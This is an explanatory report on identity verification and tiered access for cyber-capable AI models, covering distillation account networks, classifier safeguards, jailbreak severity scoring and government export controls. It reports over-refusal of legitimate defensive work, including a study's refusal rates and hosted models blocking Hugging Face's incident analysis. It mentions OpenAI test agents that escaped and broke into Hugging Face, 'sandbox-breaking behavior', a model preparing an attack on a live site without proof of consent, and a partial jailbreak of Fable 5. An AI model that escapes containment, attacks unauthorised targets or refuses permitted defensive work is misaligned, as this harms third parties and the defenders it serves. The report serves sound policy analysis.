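The largest disclosed networks of false accounts were used for distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three Chinese developers bought access from proxy services. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

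Lawfare reports a later, larger campaign that Anthropic attributed to people affiliated with Alibaba. The last row of this table comes from the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in its September report. The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals should not be added.

| Campaign | Exchanges | False accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, disclosed in February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 in total |
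| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | About 1,150 in total, or 26 a day |
| Alibaba, busiest day between May and July 2026 | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 in one day |

The NSA, FBI and CISA made similar accusations on 8 September, naming six Chinese companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) adds that the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' AI strategy. Anthropic bases its own attributions on internet addresses, shared payment methods and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is detailed, but Anthropic has not published the underlying data and is accusing its competitors.

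In some cases the person who wrote the prompt may not have known it was going to Claude. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of sending their customers' prompts to Claude through false accounts and presenting the answers as their own, which exposed sensitive military and government data. Verifying the account holder could not have identified these customers.

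Most Claude accounts have never required an identity check, so these numbers don't show that such checks fail. The cases mainly show how easily someone can open thousands of accounts without one. Anthropic says the fraudsters most often got in through its programs for students, start-ups and security researchers, and it has since tightened verification there.

A universal check would raise that price. If renting a willing person's identity cost $100, an illustrative figure, 24,000 accounts would cost $2.4 million, or about 15 cents for each of the 16 million exchanges. This would stop many criminals but not a company that would otherwise spend far more on research. The company could also use fewer accounts more heavily. At the per-account rate of Alibaba's busiest day, 240 accounts could complete all 16 million exchanges in about 78 days. Identity checks are therefore much more effective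 if the developer also limits how much each verified person can use, although such limits would annoy legitimate heavy users.

### Companies that exist only on paper

An attacker can also apply as a company. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) tested how easy it is to set up a company anonymously. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to firms around the world that create companies for clients. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none. Such a company has a genuine registration number, but the developer learns little from it about who controls the company.

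A front company can claim to do security testing. US prosecutors said in 2018 that the criminal group FIN7 had used a company called Combi Security, which advertised penetration testing, to appear legitimate and recruit hackers. Some recruits may have believed they were working for an ordinary security firm.

Anthropic's one-year rule would delay a newly created front company, although criminals can buy an old, inactive one. The certificates and client references it requires from small firms would be harder to fake. But a testing firm can avoid that route if it has one of several other proofs in its own name, such as a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a flaw. Such a credit is good evidence of skill, but it does little to show that the firm is honest. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies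 that it had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic does not promise to approve everyone who has one of these proofs, so its reviewers can still investigate further.

OpenAI's contract terms add a financial penalty. A customer that gives false information is in breach, and one whose approved credentials somebody misuses must cover the resulting third-party claims, with no limit on liability. This will matter to a bank, but not to a front company that has no assets to pay claims with.

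### Access through cloud partners

Many customers use a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the cloud company holds the customer's name, payment details and login history. The proxy services that Anthropic describes spread their accounts across its API and several cloud platforms. A developer that bans somebody from its own service may not recognise the same person on a cloud platform.

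Anthropic closes part of this gap for its cyber program by requiring cloud customers to apply to Anthropic as well. The customer proves that it administers the cloud account by running a command, and Anthropic links that account to the application. OpenAI also requires its own approval for Daybreak on Amazon Bedrock.

Developers still need to monitor how customers use a model after approving them. Anthropic normally requires that a person be able to review automated safety alerts. Bedrock doesn't yet support this, so only organisations with an exemption from data retention can currently use the program there. Botcrawl reported in April that OpenAI might limit its more permissive cyber models on other companies' platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose of a request. These limits apply to the special programs; for ordinary customers of a cloud service, the AI developer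 still relies on the cloud company's checks.

### What honest applicants give up

Passport scans are worth stealing because people cannot easily change the details on them, as they could a password. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that attackers who had compromised a contractor might have obtained ID photographs of about 70,000 users. Persona serves many companies, so a breach there could affect people who have never heard of it. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Anthropic's privacy policy of July 2026 lists templates of facial geometry among the data the company may collect, and people cannot replace their faces after a leak.

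A hostile government could use a list of verified cyber users to learn who studies software flaws and where to find them. Google reported in January 2021 that North Korean hackers were posing as security researchers to break into real researchers' computers. People who investigate government spyware, or who live under a government that punishes such work, have good reasons to remain anonymous, but both companies require them to identify themselves before they get stronger functions.

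Other researchers cannot join even if they want to. Individuals cannot apply for OpenAI's Red tier or either of Anthropic's upper tiers, however skilled they are. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* mentions tighter limits for high-risk organisations and countries. Excluding a whole country also excludes the people who defend its hospitals and banks.

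Verification errors also exclude people. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi describes an independent researcher's ID check that repeatedly failed and restarted. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since April could not meet the new login rules with a work email address. OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal account, which OpenAI then refused even though Persona's check had succeeded. These two forum complaints don't show how often such errors happen, but OpenAI has admitted removing some individuals' access after a technical fault in its verification process and told them to apply again. Its support staff cannot overrule or explain verification decisions.

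Some banks have closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms because checking these customers properly costs more than their accounts bring in. A developer that earns $20 a month from an independent researcher has the same incentive to turn the researcher away.

### Proving a fact without giving a name

Cryptographers have designed credentials that prove one fact about a person and hide the rest. WhatsApp's Private Processing already uses a simple one to show that a request comes from a real user. For an AI developer, a fuller version could work as follows:

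1. An issuer, such as a passport office or a professional body, checks the person and signs a digital credential, which the person keeps on a phone.
2. The developer asks for one fact, for example that the holder has a current certificate in penetration testing.
3. The phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation which shows that the issuer signed a credential containing that fact. The proof does not reveal the name or anything else in the credential.
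4. The phone also creates a pseudonym that is always the same for this developer and different for every other company.

The fixed pseudonym would let the developer ban someone without knowing who they are, and would stop one person from opening a thousand accounts with one credential. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version that proves only that the holder is a real person. Such a credential would answer the first of the four questions without a passport scan and make a network of 24,000 false accounts much harder to build.

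Pseudonymous credentials would not end resale, because a person can rent out a credential as easily as an account. They would also make it harder for the police to find an attacker. A scheme could let a court order the issuer to reveal the name behind a pseudonym, but researchers who fear their own government would then have to trust its courts. OpenAI and Anthropic would first have to accept digital IDs, which both now refuse, requiring a physical document instead. EU countries are due to offer their citizens digital identity wallets around the end of 2026, which would give the companies a practical way to test an alternative.

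The same technique could help most with the fourth question. A hospital could sign a permission that allows the holder to test certain internet addresses until a set date. The developer's software would check each target against the permission and refuse anything outside it, and the developer's staff would not need to learn which hospital had signed it. Hospitals would have to start issuing permissions in a standard form, and an intruder who had stolen a hospital's signing key could forge one. Even so, such a permission would be better evidence that a task was authorised than passports would be.

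## Giving verified users stronger cyber functions

Developers use verification checks to decide how much cyber help each customer gets. Under tiered access, customers use the same or nearly the same underlying model, but it refuses fewer requests from verified customers.

A developer can give verified users stronger cyber functions by running classifiers on every request and changing which categories they block for a given account, or by training a separate version of the model to refuse less. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less, and said it did not intend the first preview to be significantly more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5. With either method, the public model already has most of the cyber capability, and only the safeguards keep an attacker from using it.

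### OpenAI's three tiers in May 2026

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and by May it had three levels of access. OpenAI illustrated the levels with two requests, one for a program demonstrating a published flaw in widely used web software and another for the model to use that program on a named live website.

| | GPT-5.5 (default) | GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
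|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | General work | Most defensive work, such as code review and malware analysis | Authorised penetration testing and similar specialised work |
| Demonstrate the flaw | Refuses, and offers help with finding affected software and detecting attacks | Writes the program and a practice server to run it on | – |
| Use it on a live website | – | Refuses, and offers a check that does not exploit the flaw | Prepares the attack and shows that it works on the practice server |

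The second request names a target but contains no evidence that the target's owner has agreed, and GPT-5.5-Cyber complied anyway. At this level, OpenAI relies on having chosen customers who will stick to authorised targets.

### OpenAI's current terms

What Daybreak's Blue and Red tiers unlock depends on the model, according to OpenAI:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
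| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

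An independent researcher, who can apply only for Blue, can therefore get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from GPT-6.2 Astra.

After approval, Daybreak takes effect only when an administrator has enabled it for particular users or projects and someone turns it on for a request. Most of a company's work therefore stays under the standard safeguards. Some refusals remain even in Red, and customers may use Daybreak only for their own internal security work.

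### Mythos, Fable and Project Glasswing

Anthropic began by giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, while OpenAI was trying to make its defensive tools widely available, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). ITPro reports that Anthropic's early partners included Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco.

This scheme, which Anthropic called Project Glasswing, was meant to let organisations that secure critical software find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains. By June, Glasswing had about 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

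That month Anthropic released one model under two names. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, and everyone else got Fable 5. When Fable's classifiers flag a request about hacking, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user is told. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocked |
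| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Blocked until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can also find, scanning public systems | Allowed in part |
| Benign | Secure coding, log analysis, incident response, studying how malware works | Allowed, apart from mistakes |

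Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk requests, a practice it calls a safety margin. The classifier lets a request through only if it looks clearly safe, which makes it more likely to catch a slightly disguised attack. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Claude model.

The restrictions have since changed. Fable 5.1, released at the end of August, is allowed to look for flaws in software but not to write exploits for them. The current version, Fable 5.2, still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing.

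Access to Mythos has also widened a great deal. Since October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers, all of which now include Mythos 5.2:

- Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether suspected flaws are real.
- Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development.
- Specialized Access adds tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers.

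Anthropic aims to answer applications for the lowest tier within two days. It forbids some requests in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. In seven months, Anthropic went from selecting about 40 organisations to letting any independent researcher on a paid plan apply.

### How often the safeguards trigger

Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5 that the weaker model took over in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes justified blocks, so the share of sessions with mistaken blocks must be lower.

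But a low average can hide a serious problem for a few users. If 2% of sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted all of them, the overall interruption rate would still be only 2%. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had automatically rerouted routine incident-response, detection and forensic tasks. The rate also depends on the subject. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

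Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs requests to different AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

Anthropic has twice reduced how often its safeguards interrupt cyber work. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, it told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. If both reductions applied to the same traffic, about 16% of the original interruptions would remain.

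This is a rough estimate because the two figures cover different products. Part of the first reduction also came from allowing users to look for flaws, which is a policy change rather than a classifier improvement. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's.

### Defenders wrongly refused

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse legitimate cybersecurity requests. It used 2,390 requests, all legitimate, from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but refused more often for some of the most urgent work, including 43.8% of requests about hardening systems (making them more difficult to attack) and 34.3% of those about analysing malware.

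The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained sensitive words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students stated that they had permission, compared with 11.6% of requests without such a statement. When a request contained both a sensitive word and a statement of permission, the refusal rate was 50%, although the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

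Students may have mentioned permission mainly when their request sounded suspicious. To check this, Campbell and colleagues reworded refused requests to remove the mention of permission, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that mentioning permission itself made refusals more likely, but some of the fall may have come from asking a second time.

The study tested three models from 2024, so its percentages don't apply to Fable 5.2 or Astra. It also counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals. The finding about permission is more likely to hold for newer models, because attackers can claim permission in the same words as defenders, and a model that trusted the claim would be easy to fool. The developer therefore needs evidence of permission from outside the prompt, and an account's access tier can supply at least part of it.

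### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped test agents broke into Hugging Face, which did not yet know who was behind the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Leading hosted models blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code.

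The defenders switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. None of the stolen credentials in the log left the company, which would have been a good reason to use a local model even if the hosted ones had done the analysis.

The attacking models had fewer restrictions than the defenders' models. Elastic reports OpenAI's statement that it had reduced their cyber refusals for the test.

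Hugging Face does not name the hosted models that failed. If Fable 5 was one of them, the block was a mistake by Anthropic's own standard, because its list for that model classes log analysis and incident response as benign. An investigator may trigger such a block by uploading an attacker's commands, since Anthropic says the classifiers on its Opus 5 models check everything the model reads, including files.

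OpenAI and Anthropic already had verification schemes when Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, said that no frontier developer offered people responding to an attack a verified route around the safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Her claim was too strong, because OpenAI had listed malware analysis among the uses of Trusted Access for Cyber since May, and Anthropic's scheme covered some of its other models. Hugging Face does not mention applying to either scheme.

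But Kelley was right about companies that have not enrolled before an attack begins. Two days is quick for a decision on an application, but some of the ARTEX attackers needed less than three hours. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, and adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Companies that cannot afford such machines should apply for verified access before an attack.

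### Whether early access helps defenders more

The argument for tiers has three premises: defenders gain more than attackers from early access, developers can tell the two apart, and people without approval can't get the withheld functions anyway.

The best evidence for the first comes from Mozilla, which has used successive Claude models throughout 2026 to look for flaws in its Firefox browser. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security that each round had left fewer and subtler flaws to find, which suggests that Mozilla is fixing flaws faster than new ones appear. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in their respective searches. Firefox still had flaws that only the stronger model was finding, so it mattered that Mozilla got that model before attackers did.

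In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published flaws. Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%, or about 150 fewer. Descriptions of some of these flaws may have been in the models' training data. An unnamed security company gave Anthropic a more useful result, that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found. OpenAI has said less about results. It reported in May that testers had used GPT-5.5-Cyber to confirm severe flaws, and promised details later.

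Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from a published patch, so a fix can increase the danger for people who don't install it. A browser updates itself within days, but a hospital may run old software for years. The evidence for the first premise is therefore good for widely used software with a large team behind it, but weaker for other software.

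### Whether developers can tell defenders from attackers

Identity checks seldom show whether a customer has permission to carry out a particular task. An access tier therefore mostly separates people who have given their name, and have something to lose, from people who have not.

Identity checks still help, because most criminals don't want to show a passport. But if the checks stop 95 of 100 attackers, the other five get a model that refuses less and an account that reviewers have already judged trustworthy. Developers therefore have to monitor approved customers at least as closely as anonymous ones. The lower tiers should also withhold whatever defenders rarely need, as both companies' tiers roughly do.

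### Whether withheld functions stay withheld

Fable 5's safeguards did well in tests before its release. In Anthropic's internal evaluation, the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on attack tasks, but the testers didn't try to evade them. An outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of the partner's harmful requests. These were single requests, so the result doesn't cover attacks split into harmless-looking parts. More than 1,000 hours of further testing produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

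Within three days of the launch, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a narrower method. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. By this account, the researchers had entered the safety margin but had not reached any ability unique to Mythos.

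Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

The dispute led Anthropic and its partners to draft a scale for how serious a jailbreak is, from 0 to 4. It takes account of:

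- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily someone could discover it.

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating whatever the other scores are. A jailbreak that made a model find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect it, but would score zero today. Amazon's finding would probably also score zero if Anthropic is right about the weaker models.

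It makes sense to measure against existing tools, because an attacker gains nothing from unlocking what a free model already does. But the developer usually runs this comparison itself, which gives it an easy defence. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping with the scale, but they all sell access to Claude. A body with no stake in the model's release should do the scoring.

Anthropic controlled access to the restricted model less well. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The group did not need a jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reports that it guessed where the model was by using leaked information about Anthropic's habits and the access of a member who worked for a contractor to the company. When Bloomberg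 broke the story, the group had been using the model regularly for about two weeks, though reportedly not for cyberattacks.

The account comes from one person familiar with the matter, though screenshots and a live demonstration supported it. The list failed on its first day, when it had about 40 organisations, which is a bad sign because it now includes many more. Someone who reaches a Mythos model directly does not have to get past Fable's classifiers. The third premise is therefore fairly well supported for people who only have Fable, but poorly supported for people with a contact inside an approved company or one of the developer's suppliers.

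### Who decides

Developers mostly decide who gets stronger cyber functions. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security more broadly. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. A testing firm that builds its business on Mythos therefore depends on Anthropic's opinion of its conduct.

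In June 2026 the US government overruled a developer on who could use its models. On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, it applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they sent requests, so it suspended both models for everybody. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

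The order cut off American defenders as well as the foreigners it targeted for nearly three weeks. If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique that prompted it gave attackers nothing they could not get from weaker models. The government could not be sure of that on 12 June, and a temporary halt while it found out was not absurd. But a published procedure would have required a comparison with weaker models first and might have settled the matter in days.

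According to Lawfare, an executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which the government sees the strongest models up to 30 days before their release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Anthropic has since promised designated agencies early access to such models and their safeguards for testing. It will also tell the government about significant jailbreaks and show officials its reports on attackers before publishing them.

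Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, which fairly describes the incentives. A company that has just lost its two best models for weeks has a strong reason to volunteer. Early testing is still useful, because the government knows things about foreign attackers that a company does not. Anthropic wants binding rules that apply equally to every leading developer, with a durable and transparent process.

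The US government also influences who can become a customer, and not only through the joint review of applications for Anthropic's top tier. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 at the end of August, only US organisations could use it, and the company was coordinating with the government on wider access. A German hospital may therefore have had to wait for a US government decision, even if it could prove its identity.

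### Whether the tiers favour large firms

Critics object that tiers help the companies that need help least. Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco already had large security teams when they got Mythos Preview. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability held by only 200 organisations makes hardly any difference to the industry.

The rules for the upper tiers also suit large firms. Anthropic requires background checks, company-controlled devices and an enterprise or API account for Red Team Access. Small organisations often have no security staff and hire outside firms, but OpenAI does not let ordinary Daybreak customers use their access on behalf of clients and directs them to a separate partner scheme. Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service that a customer provides to clients.

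Large firms maintain the software that everybody else uses, which is a good reason to give them access first. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, a village school that uses the browser gets the fix too, without applying for access. But giving large firms access does not help a small organisation with software it wrote for itself, or with an attack on its own network.

Anthropic has tried to reach smaller defenders in other ways. It is working with security companies on products that run Mythos in the background and return only a patch or an alert, so the customer cannot ask the model for an exploit. Any business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can already use Mythos to scan its code through Claude Security. Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund of Claude credits for organisations that secure open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain.

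Products that limit the output are a promising compromise, but they still carry some risk because an attacker can learn where a flaw is from a report that describes it and suggests a fix. Claude Security is meant for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source project and submit it for scanning. The AI developer would need to check that the customer maintains the project, or send the findings to the people who do.

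Credits are less useful to maintainers than they may seem, because a volunteer still has to read each report and test each patch. Paying people to do that work would help small projects more than another scan. Anthropic had earlier donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations, about a ninth of the value of the new credits.
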